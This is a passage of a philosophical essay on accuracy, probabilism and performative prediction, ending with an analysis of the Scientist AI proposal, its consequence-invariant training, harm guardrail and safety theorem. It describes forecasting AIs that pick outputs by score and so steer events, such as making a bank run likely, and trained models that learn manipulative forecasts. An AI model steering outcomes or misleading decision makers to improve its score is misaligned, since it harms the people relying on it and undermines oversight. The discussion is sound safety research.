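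It also makes calculation worthless, because a coherent reasoner is already certain of the puzzle's answer. Good's theorem therefore gives her no reason to finish it. To explain why the woman should calculate, we have to treat it as possible that the square is a 4, even though logic rules this out. If we do, she expects finishing the puzzle to lower her score from 0.5 to 0.

Pettigrew considers someone who knows that classical logic is correct but doesn't know all the logical facts. According to the encyclopedia, he draws on a suggestion Ian Hacking made in 1967 in a different context. The relevant worlds are those that remain open to the person, even if they are inconsistent. T is true in some of these worlds and false in others, so the woman's credences of 0.5 in T and 0.5 in not-T are no longer dominated. Credences of 0.6 in each are still dominated, because she knows that exactly one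 of T and not-T is true. Pettigrew calls the resulting norm personal probabilism.

The norm is easier to meet for people who have worked out less. Someone who had realised neither that T and not-T exclude each other nor that one of them must be true would treat all four combinations of truth values as open. The hull of these combinations is the whole square, so any credences would pass. Thinking takes time, so to say whether he should have thought harder, we need to know how much of his time the improvement is worth, just as we did with the doctor's tests.

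One could instead insist that only consistent worlds matter. Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, asks what could justify this. The natural answer is that inconsistent worlds can't be actual, so nobody's credences will ever be scored in them. But many philosophers think people can discover some necessary truths, such as that water is H₂O, only by investigation. If so, the same reasoning rules out worlds where water is something else. A medieval scholar with a credence of 0.5 that water is H₂O then scored 0.25 in every possible world and should have been certain, which is a ridiculous thing to ask of someone who knew no chemistry.

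Dethier argues that the two cases differ in whether they require evidence. The scholar needed observations to find out what water is, but nobody needs observations to establish a tautology. Since a measure of distance from the truth doesn't reflect this difference, the argument for probabilism needs a premise about evidence as well as premises about accuracy. This seems right for anyone who accepts that some necessary truths need empirical support. It weakens the claim that accuracy alone grounds probabilism, but adding a premise about evidence doesn't make the argument depend on the reasoner's preferences.

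### Getting closer to coherence

A reasoner who can't reach perfect coherence won't always become more accurate by getting closer to it. The man with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain could change them to 0.9 and 0.15, which add up to 1.05 instead of 1.2. If it rains, his Brier score falls from 0.52 to about 0.03, but if it stays dry, it rises to 1.53.

Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have argued that limited reasoners still benefit from approaching coherence, provided they approach it in the right way. For the Brier score, de Finetti's geometry shows what the right way is. Let p be the coherent point nearest to someone's credences c, and suppose she moves a fraction t of the way from c to p. Her squared distance from a world v is then

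|v − p|² + 2(1 − t)(p − c)·(v − p) + (1 − t)²|p − c|².

The middle product is never negative, as the proof of the dominance theorem showed. So as t grows, the last term shrinks and the middle one can't increase, which means every step along this line makes her more accurate in every world. When the man has moved halfway, to credences of 0.55 and 0.55, his score is 0.505 whether or not it rains, compared with 0.52 at the start and 0.50 at the end.

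Finding the nearest coherent point can take a huge amount of computation, since thirty independent yes-or-no questions produce more than a billion worlds. But the man can repair his credences about rain without checking how they fit with everything else he believes. The repair lowers his total Brier score in every world, because the total is the sum of a separate score for each proposition. Logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, also works without full coherence, which it reaches only in the limit.

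These results give a limited reasoner a reason to make any repair to her credences that takes no time or effort. They don't determine which repairs to make first when time is short. Repairing her credences about medicine may bring a smaller guaranteed gain in accuracy than repairing her credences about grass, and to choose between them she needs a view about how important each subject is.

### Questions and budgets from outside

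Suppose a hospital wants a diagnostic program that has no preferences of its own. The staff can choose what accuracy leaves open, which is the agenda (whether this patient is infected), the measure (the quadratic score) and the budget (one procedure). The program calculates an expected score of 0.16 for the test and 0.175 for the scan, and the staff order the test. Calculating these scores is a kind of prediction, and the program doesn't need to want an accurate result to do it.

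With a fixed budget, the staff also don't have to state explicitly how much accuracy is worth. But if they let the program choose its questions and ask only for the lowest inaccuracy score, it will do best by answering only tautologies.

If the program orders tests itself, the case is less clear. It then selects the action with the lowest expected inaccuracy, and on views that identify preferences with dispositions to choose, it prefers some actions to others. The staff set this preference, but many human preferences are shaped by upbringing and are still preferences. The program's preference could be very narrow, covering only which permitted test to run on a given question. The program would need no view about whether the patient should live or whether anyone should ask the question.

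The staff can't approve each step of a calculation as they approve each test, because the program may take millions of steps per second. They can instead choose a procedure in advance, such as a routine that checks possibilities in a fixed order and stops after a minute. This routine doesn't compare one calculation with another, so we have no reason to attribute a preference to it. A program that estimates the value of each possible calculation before choosing would use its time better, but it would again be ranking its own actions.

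Even that program can't evaluate every calculation before starting it. Estimating the value of a calculation is another calculation, which would also have to be evaluated first, so the program would never start. At some level, then, any limited reasoner, including a person, follows a routine that it hasn't evaluated.

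## What happens when a credence changes the fact it is about?

The dominance argument for probabilism assumes that a reasoner's credences don't affect which world is actual. This assumption is harmless for most propositions, since Ana's credence about rain doesn't affect the weather. But a nervous speaker who expects to stumble over her words is more likely to stumble. Philosophers use the term "act-state dependence" for cases where adopting a credence, or announcing a forecast, changes whether the proposition is true.

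Dominance is a bad guide to action in such cases. Konek and Levinstein give the example of someone who decides each evening whether to turn on his oven. Whether he is going to eat well or go hungry, he would rather not pay for gas. Leaving the oven off is therefore better in both cases, but if he leaves it off, he will go hungry.

### A mind-reader who rewards incoherence

Hilary Greaves, Michael Caie and Catrin Campbell-Moore have used cases of this kind to challenge accuracy arguments. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has credences in X and not-X and nothing else. A mind-reader controls whether X is true, and he follows these rules:

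- If her credences are 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, he makes X true.
- If she has any other credences, and her credence in X is above 0.5, he makes X false.
- If she has any other credences, and her credence in X is 0.5 or lower, he makes X true.

Credences of 0.8 and 0.1 are incoherent, since they add up to 0.9. But their Brier score is only 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With any other pair, her credence in X is at least 0.5 away from the truth value, so she scores at least 0.25. If the other pair is coherent, her credence in not-X is equally far off, so she scores at least 0.5.

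| Credences in X and not-X | Score if X is true | Score if X is false | Score she would actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 | 1.445 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The dominance theorem still holds. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 are more accurate than hers whether X is true or false. But if she adopted them, the mind-reader would make X false, and her inaccuracy score would rise from 0.05 to 1.445.

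### Restricting the argument

According to the encyclopedia, Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that 0.8 and 0.1 are the only credences that aren't irrational in this case. They replace Undominated Dominance with causal decision theory, which judges an option by what it would bring about. When credences have no effect on the facts, their approach gives the same results as Undominated Dominance, so probabilism holds in those cases, though not in every case.

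Joyce adds a condition called ratifiability, which requires an option to look best even supposing one has chosen it. Pettigrew leaves this out. The condition makes no difference here, because a woman with credences of 0.8 and 0.1 would still lose accuracy by changing them. But it would matter if the mind-reader had predicted her credences yesterday and fixed the truth of X then. If she now has 0.8 and 0.1, X is already true, and she would do better with 1 and 0. If she has 1 and 0, X is already false, and she would do better with 0 and 1. Any other credences have the same problem, so none are ratifiable. Joyce's condition then seems to leave her with no rational option. Without it, she can choose according to how likely she thinks each prediction was.

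The restriction is more serious than this strange example suggests. Suppose the speaker's chance of stumbling is 0.2 + 0.6x, where x is her credence that she will stumble. If x is 0, her chance of stumbling is 0.2, so a credence of 0.8 in *not* stumbling has the best expected accuracy. The pair 0 and 0.8 is incoherent, and its expected Brier score is 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36. The best coherent pairs, 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, have an expected score of 0.40. So if we judge credences by the accuracy they bring about, ordinary nerves can make an incoherent pair better than any coherent one, and probabilism fails for many of the opinions people have about their own performance.

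### Having a credence and adopting it

Konek and Levinstein reject this way of judging credences. They start from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective records what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Actions should make the world match our desires, whereas beliefs should match the world.

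Konek and Levinstein therefore separate the state of having a credence from the act of adopting it. The state is good to the extent that it fits the facts, and the act is good to the extent that it causes what the person wants. They think epistemic rationality concerns the state, so someone who wants only accuracy may have a good reason to bring about a credence that it would be irrational to have.

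This fits the mind-reader case well. If the woman knows his rules and knows that her credences are 0.8 and 0.1, she can work out that X is true. Her credence of 0.8 in X is therefore too low, even though adopting it was the best thing she could do. But coherent credences don't fit her evidence either. If her credence in X is above 0.5, she can work out that X is false, and if it is 0.5 or lower, she can work out that X is true. The view preserves probabilism, but she can see that any credences she adopts are wrong.

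The hardest case for accuracy theorists comes from Greaves and doesn't reward incoherence. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − 0.5x of coming out to play. In the table, her credence that each of them will come out is assumed to equal that chance.

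| Credence in the child she can see | Credence in each of the other ten | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Emily can therefore expect to be most accurate overall if she denies the existence of a child in plain view. This may not hold for other measures of accuracy in the same set-up, but for any measure someone could construct a similar case in which denying an obvious fact raises her expected overall accuracy. Greaves concluded that any plausible accuracy-first theory would imply that Emily should deny the obvious fact in such cases.

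On Konek and Levinstein's view, taking the bribe is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy, but the resulting state is irrational. Once Emily is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the ten will come out, she expects her credences to score a perfect 0, so strict propriety gives her no reason to change them. Konek and Levinstein therefore add the principle that when someone knows that her credences depart from the chances, she should base her best estimate of inaccuracy on the chances. Emily's evidence makes it certain that all eleven children will be there, so she should estimate that her credences score 1 and that certainty in all eleven would score 0.

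This gives the right answer, but the answer now depends largely on Emily's evidence about chances. Konek and Levinstein also concede that the principle isn't fully general, because someone could offer a bribe for false beliefs about the chances themselves.

Their view also leaves some cases open. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. A credence of x has an expected quadratic penalty of x(1 − x), so he would do best to adopt 0 or 1. But any credence he has will match the chance exactly, so all of them pass when evaluated as states.

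Alice's insecure boss will promote her with a chance of 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will be promoted. If her credence is 0.3, she knows that her chance is 0.7, so she prefers having a credence of 0.7. But if she moved to 0.7, her chance would fall to 0.3. She 
has no reason to prefer another credence only if hers is 0.5. Greaves takes 0.5 to be Alice's only rational credence. Konek and Levinstein reply that an Alice with some other credence wouldn't most prefer to be at 0.5, so their theory doesn't straightforwardly recommend it. Greaves seems right, because a credence is defective if its owner can see that it is wrong, and 0.5 is the only credence Alice can have without that defect.

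Kurt Sylvan offers a different reason not to take bribes. He agrees that accuracy is the fundamental value for credences, but thinks we should respect it rather than promote it. Someone who respects honesty won't tell a lie to stop two other people from lying. Similarly, Emily would fail to respect accuracy if she denied that there was a child in front of her in order to be right about ten others.

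Caie and Selim Berker think we should give up the accuracy argument for probabilism instead. Accuracy theorists took dominance from decision theory, so it looks suspicious if they keep using it where decision theorists don't. They can answer that a credence's effects don't matter if accuracy is a standard for credences and not a goal, but then they need a defence of dominance that doesn't come from decision theory.

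### Forecasts that influence events

Ana can't change the weather by forecasting it, but she could affect whether the local petrol stations run dry this weekend if a newspaper published her forecast of that. Drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks early and so help to cause one. Suppose that if she announces a probability of p, the probability of a shortage becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. Computer scientists call a forecast performative if it influences the event it predicts.

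Ana's forecast is self-consistent if announcing a probability p makes the actual probability of a shortage p. This requires p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. If f is the probability that results from her forecast, her expected quadratic score is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The first term measures how unpredictable the shortage is, and the second measures how wrong she is about its probability.

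| Forecast p | Resulting probability f | f(1 − f) | (p − f)² | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The self-consistent forecast has the worst expected score. Ana gets the probability wrong by 0.2 if she announces 0 or 1, but she also makes the shortage easier to predict, and she gains more from this than she loses by being wrong. The quadratic rule is still strictly proper, but strict propriety doesn't guarantee that honesty is best when the probability depends on the forecast.

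If Ana announces 0 and understands her readers, her credence in a shortage is 0.2, which is exactly right. The scoring rule rewards her for what she announces, unlike the mind-reader, who rewarded the woman for what she believed.

### How often does honesty lose?

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a model in which an event's probability moves some fraction of the way towards the forecast. In Ana's case, the original probability is 0.5 and it moves 60 per cent of the way. Chan proves that for any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically, and any original probability other than 0, 0.5 and 1, the forecaster can improve her expected score by shifting her forecast slightly away from the original probability.

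Suppose the original probability is 0.6 and it moves 25 per cent of the way to the forecast. On the quadratic rule, Ana's best forecast is 0.65, which raises the probability to about 0.61. Her expected score is then 0.239, slightly better than the 0.240 she would expect from an honest forecast of 0.6 (lower is better). A forecaster who cares only about her score will therefore forecast 0.65.

In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts make the event less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because everyone expects her to win. The best forecast is then too cautious instead of too extreme. Chan counts any forecast other than the original probability as a misreport, which seems wrong in this model. If the original probability is 0.8 and the forecaster announces 0.8, the probability falls to about 0.69, so always announcing the original probability would mislead anyone who relied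 on the forecast.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent. They prove that for every strictly proper rule and every self-consistent forecast short of certainty, some pattern of influence makes a different forecast score better, even when no other forecast is self-consistent. They also show that such cases are typical. For a smooth pattern of influence drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the probability is 1 that no forecast short of certainty is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

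The reason is that when Ana departs from a self-consistent forecast by a small amount δ, the penalty for being wrong grows only with δ², while the probability of the event changes in proportion to δ. This change usually makes the event more predictable if she moves in one direction and less predictable if she moves in the other. If she moves in the more predictable direction and δ is small enough, the gain in predictability outweighs the penalty. An honest forecast can get the best score only if these first-order effects cancel out. They do in the petrol example, because 0.5 is the point of greatest unpredictability, but a move in either direction then improves her score.

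Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, with two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In Ana's case this limit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the actual error is 0.2. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 random patterns of influence. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. These are toy models, but they suggest that the errors aren't always negligible.

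### Changing the scoring rule

If a question has two outcomes and forecasts have only a limited influence on the event, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a strictly proper scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close as anyone likes to the probability that forecast produces. With an exponential rule of the kind they use, Ana's best forecast can be 0.525, which produces a probability of 0.515.

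But this rule penalizes an error near 2/3 about 22,000 times as heavily as an error of the same size near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similar guarantee must have such imbalances, which grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They point out that it would make no sense to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2, and that an AI model trained this way might become much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence of a given strength.

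Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed amount and fining her if an audit shows that she misreported. If larger misreports are more likely to be caught, her best policy is to report the original probability. This might work for a financial institution, since investigators can demand its documents. But Chan admits it isn't clear how to fine an algorithm, and the auditor must already know a good deal about the right answer.

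In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij propose scoring the forecaster by an unbiased estimate of how far her forecast is from the probability it produces. In the petrol example, this keeps the (p − f)² column and drops the f(1 − f) column. Ana would then expect a penalty of 0.04 for announcing 0 and no penalty for announcing 0.5.

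A single weekend isn't enough to estimate (p − f)², because Ana's town either has a shortage or doesn't. But suppose two similar towns receive the same forecast and their shortages are independent. We can record each result as 1 for a shortage and 0 for no shortage, subtract each from p, and multiply the two differences. The expected value of this product is exactly (p − f)². Scoring forecasts by the product removes the reward for making events predictable, but it is possible only where there are similar, independent cases to compare.

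### Asking what would follow each decision

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2. There will be many infections if and only if they don't order it, so the actual probability is 0 after a forecast above 1/2 and 1 after any other forecast. No forecast matches because the policy changes abruptly at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if the probabilities change continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast always matches the probabilities it produces.

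We can solve this by asking for two forecasts, one for infections with distancing and one for infections without it. A forecast of few infections with distancing and many without it is correct whichever policy the government adopts, because the forecast affects infections only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only what can cause what, we can guarantee that a correct forecast exists only if the question's conditions block every route by which the forecast could affect the event.

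But a forecaster can still influence which policy the government chooses. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which we adapt to medicine. Treatment A has a 0.5 chance of curing a patient and treatment B has a 0.25 chance. A doctor asks a forecaster for each treatment's chance of a cure, uses the treatment with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast, with the logarithmic rule.

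If the forecaster is honest, the doctor uses A and his expected score is 0.69. If he says that A has only a 0.2 chance of working and gives an honest forecast for B, she uses B and his expected score is 0.56. Lower scores are better, so he does better by steering her to the worse treatment, and nobody tests his lie about A. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the doctor always picks the treatment she would prefer if she knew the truth.

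One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how good the result is for the decision maker. But someone must then specify the decision maker's utilities, and the forecaster gains a stake in the outcome. Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each with the difference between their own score and the others' average score. An easily predictable treatment improves everyone's score equally, so no forecaster benefits from steering the doctor towards it.

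Suppose the doctor judges each treatment by the most favourable forecast she receives for it. If one forecaster lies and says 0.2 for treatment A while the other honestly says 0.5, she uses A. The liar's expected score is then 0.92 and the honest forecaster's is 0.69, where lower is better. If both lie to make her use B, their scores are equal, but either could gain by telling the truth about A. The forecasters are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only their own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker picks her preferred option and the forecasts about it are honest.

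The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about options the decision maker doesn't take, since they gain nothing by lying about them but may lose nothing either. In a small simulated environment, Hudson found that training models on this competitive score made their predictions more accurate and led to better decisions. The training also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned, faster and more fully than simply taking away the incentive to manipulate.

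### Accurate credences and good scores

Oesterheld and colleagues study oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Whether such a system has a motive to influence events depends on how it arrives at its forecasts. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent.

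Suppose a program makes a forecast, observes how often runs follow forecasts like it, and makes that frequency its next forecast. At each step it treats the frequencies as given and fits its forecast to them. It will end up at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. In Ana's example, the same procedure would take it from 0 to 0.2, 0.32, 0.39 and eventually 0.5.

A second program works out how likely a run would be after each possible forecast, then publishes the forecast with the lowest expected quadratic score. In the bank example, that forecast is 1. It raises the probability of a run to about 0.95 and has an expected score of 0.054, whereas an honest forecast of 0.1 would score 0.09. The program makes a run very likely when it could have kept the risk low, because the outcome is easier to predict when a run is nearly certain than when it is merely unlikely.

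Both programs may have excellent credences. The second announces 1, but its credence in a run after it publishes that forecast is about 0.95, which is correct. It has a motive to steer events because it selects its outputs by the scores they will get. On views that identify preferences with dispositions to choose, it prefers some outcomes to others, if only because they are easier to predict. The first program also affects the bank, and it can do harm if it starts in the wrong place. But if it moves towards 0.9, the reason isn't that runs are easier to score well on, so it has no motive to cause one.

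Hudson describes several ways developers might build the second kind of program without intending to. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Developers or markets might select the models with the best records, which would favour those whose forecasts happen to make events predictable. Or someone might train a model entirely on historical data and then deploy it where people act on its forecasts. Since no forecast can change the past, the two kinds of program could perform identically throughout training and differ only after deployment.

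## Has anyone designed an AI with ideal credences and no goals?

The program that pushed its bank towards a run had accurate credences, but it chose its forecasts by the scores they would get. The Scientist AI is an attempt to design a system with near-ideal credences and no motive to steer events. It comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, several of them at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. They have published a specification and a mathematical safety argument, both responding to how developers now train language models.

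### What training rewards

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they use the logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper, to score the model's predictions of texts that people have already written. The model can't change those texts, so it can't lower its penalty by influencing the world, and pretraining gives it no incentive to try.

A pretrained model can still behave as if it had goals. If a text begins as a letter from a man begging to keep his job, an accurate predictor gives high probabilities to more pleading, and drawing tokens from these probabilities produces a plea. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues conclude that such a model isn't goal-directed as a predictor but often acts like an agent when it generates text, because the people it imitates are agents.

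In the second stage, developers reward the model for answers that people like or for actions that succeed. Suppose the model is asked "Do we use only a tenth of our brains?" and answers "yes" with probability x. If 70 per cent of raters approve of "yes" and the rest approve of "no", its expected approval is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x, which is highest when x is 1, whereas the expected logarithmic penalty would be lowest when x is 0.7. Like the absolute-value rule, rewarding approval favours certainty over a credence of 0.7. Developers usually weaken this effect by penalizing the model for moving too far from its pretrained state. Still, the probability of "yes" now partly reflects which answer raters reward, so it is a less reliable guide to what the model believes.

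Developers could reward a model without distorting its answers by asking for a probability and scoring it with the quadratic rule. Honesty would then be best as long as the answer couldn't affect the event. Rewarding what happens after people act on an answer is dangerous, because training then favours answers that bring about the rewarded results. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit agency" for goals that arise from such rewards, or from imitating people, without any designer specifying them.

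Fornasiere and colleagues also think that a classifier has a preference if its training gives double weight to one kind of case, which seems wrong. If errors on rainy days count double under the logarithmic rule, a weather program whose data support a 0.4 chance of rain gets its best expected score by printing 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57. The weighting distorts the forecast, but that doesn't mean the program prefers rain.

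### A scientist that wants nothing

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original proposal. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. Scientists could use the system to assess hypotheses. It could also serve as a guardrail for a separate AI agent, by estimating the harm each proposed action might cause and blocking the dangerous ones.

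The system would average over theories instead of picking one. Suppose two equally probable theories fit all the data equally well, and a drug has a 0.1 chance of harming a patient under one and a 0.7 chance under the other. The system would answer 0.4. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, it would have no drive to run an experiment that could decide between the theories. People would still have to choose what to investigate, because accuracy alone doesn't settle that.

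The 2026 paper gives the design a mathematical target. It starts with a prior P₀ over possible causal models of the world, which gives more weight to simpler ones, and conditionalizes on a dataset Dₙ. The posterior probability of y, given x, is then

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so a neural network called the Predictor, or Q, approximates them. Bengio and colleagues accept that Q will never represent a perfectly consistent probability distribution, so its credences would fall short of the ideal the design aims for. Even ideal credences could be badly wrong if the prior or the data were misleading.

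### Recording who said what

Before training, the developers would convert every text into statements that are either true or false. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs would count as facts. Almost everything else would become a record that a source said something at a certain time. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion epistemic contextualization. They also require the system to consider whether someone made each claim because it is true.

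For example, suppose a system starts with a credence of 0.5 that a compound is safe. The manufacturer would call it safe with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.6 if it isn't. When the manufacturer does call it safe, the credence should rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If a thousand websites copy the announcement, and would have copied it whether or not it was true, the credence should stay at 0.6. An independent laboratory then reports that the compound is safe, which it would do with probability 0.9 if the compound is safe and 0.1 if it isn't. The credence should now rise to about 0.93. A system that treated the manufacturer's claim as a fact would have become certain when the manufacturer made it.

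A text predictor trained on a thousand copies of a statement would assign a higher probability to seeing the same words again. In his summary of an interview with Bengio, Wiblin describes the Scientist AI as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?".

Bengio and colleagues state what the conversion must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. They also assume, without proof, that the Predictor's answers about the compound will be about the compound itself and not people's opinions of it. They argue that a single fact can explain many reports, from different sources and in different languages, more simply than a separate explanation for each report. This is plausible for a compound that laboratories have tested. But for the myth about our brains, "most people believe this" explains what people write better than the truth does. Only other evidence,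 such as brain scans, could lead the Predictor to the right answer, and many claims about history or politics have no comparable evidence. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the assumption with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about what is true or what someone has said.

### Aiming at the posterior

The training objective, J, must be zero if Q matches Pₙ's answer to every question and positive otherwise. This requirement resembles strict propriety. The average squared difference between Q and Pₙ would meet it, and is the expected loss of accuracy under the quadratic rule.

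A scoring rule compares a credence with a truth value, but no one has recorded the truth values of most claims in the data, so training has to work indirectly, by penalizing answers that don't fit the records or one another. Bengio and colleagues require an objective whose only minimum is the posterior, but they don't specify a complete objective.

They don't use accuracy arguments to justify this target, and they cite none of the philosophical literature on them. They call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the range of models considered, and not on any purpose its answers might serve. Greaves and Wallace's theorem would give a further reason to aim at it, since someone with the prior P₀ expects conditionalizing to be the most accurate plan, but that reason is only as good as the prior. So the design relies on something close to a proper loss, and adopts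 without further argument the Bayesian view that an honest reasoner should report the posterior.

The design also makes practical use of coherence. A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help to answer a question. If the question is whether a bridge will fail, it might suggest "the steel is fatigued". If the Predictor gives fatigue a probability of 0.2, and failure a probability of 0.3 with fatigue and 0.01 without it, the coherent answer is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068.

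Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and say that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator assesses them fairly. This works if the estimator is coherent, because the probability of failure is then the same whichever statement the generator suggests. But an incoherent estimator might give 0.068 after a statement about fatigue and 0.04 after one about the quality of the last inspection, so a biased generator could change the answer by choosing which statement to suggest.

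### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues don't allow training to reward, rank or select a Predictor for the effects its answers would have on the world, a restriction they call consequence invariance. It rules out rewarding the Predictor for users' approval and keeping whichever version has the best record after release, the kind of selection Hudson warned about. Developers may add what happened after release to the data for a later Predictor, but they can't use it to choose between current Predictors.

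The rule still lets the Predictor forecast consequences. It can learn how a published forecast would affect a bank, as long as training rewards it only for matching the posterior and never for what happens to the bank.

Formally, training is invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version the same way under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the red or the blue team wins, and swapping the teams leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A training process that favoured Predictors whose answers helped red to win would favour different ones after the swap, so it would not be invariant.

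In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 that the Predictor announces for "up" becomes the correct one. A Predictor could steer the number towards 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. An invariant Predictor can't follow this strategy, because swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged. If it announces 3/4 when the number is 3, it must announce 1/4 when the number is −3, which pushes the number away from 5.

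The same symmetry allows the Predictor to steer towards 0 by announcing 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3, so even an invariant Predictor could steer events in some cases. The definition also doesn't constrain the Predictor when the data already distinguish between the futures, because no relabelling can then swap them. Most futures that people care about probably can be distinguished by the data, so I think the plain ban on rewarding consequences does more to prevent steering than the symmetry does.

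### The guardrail

A separate program decides whether to release each of the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is 55 per cent, but the program withholds it because the Predictor also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing it would cause serious harm.

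In the formal version, the program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold, compared with giving no answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by 0.69. But it would release one that raised the chance from 30 to 40 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.44. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable and which events count as harmful, and Bengio and colleagues say that people must make such choices. The system around the Predictor therefore reflects those people's values, even if the Predictor has no values itself.

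### The safety theorem

A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a fixed limit, compared with never answering. The theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Before training, Predictors have random settings. We group them by their distance from the posterior, as measured by J, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C limits how much training can multiply the share in any group. After training, the share in each group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all the groups. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at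 most one in a million.

The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small enough, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either in practice. They suggest that R is tiny by imagining a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users over 100 conversational turns each would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

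The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and they probably wouldn't be. A Predictor that wrongly treated a soothing tone as a sign of safety might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one Predictor in 10,000 had this fault, R would be at least 10⁻⁴. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their estimate could collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalizes.

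Their argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. No training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. This is a good reason to expect C to be smaller than it would be if developers rewarded outcomes. But random networks almost never contain the organised processes that training builds, so R is tiny, and C could still be enormous by comparison.

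The guardrail needs a separate assumption because many small risks can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 and the effects accumulate, the log-odds rise by 5, and the probability goes from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk below the limit. They also measure danger by the posterior's probabilities, so a Predictor that causes a hazard can still count as safe if the data don't reveal that hazard.

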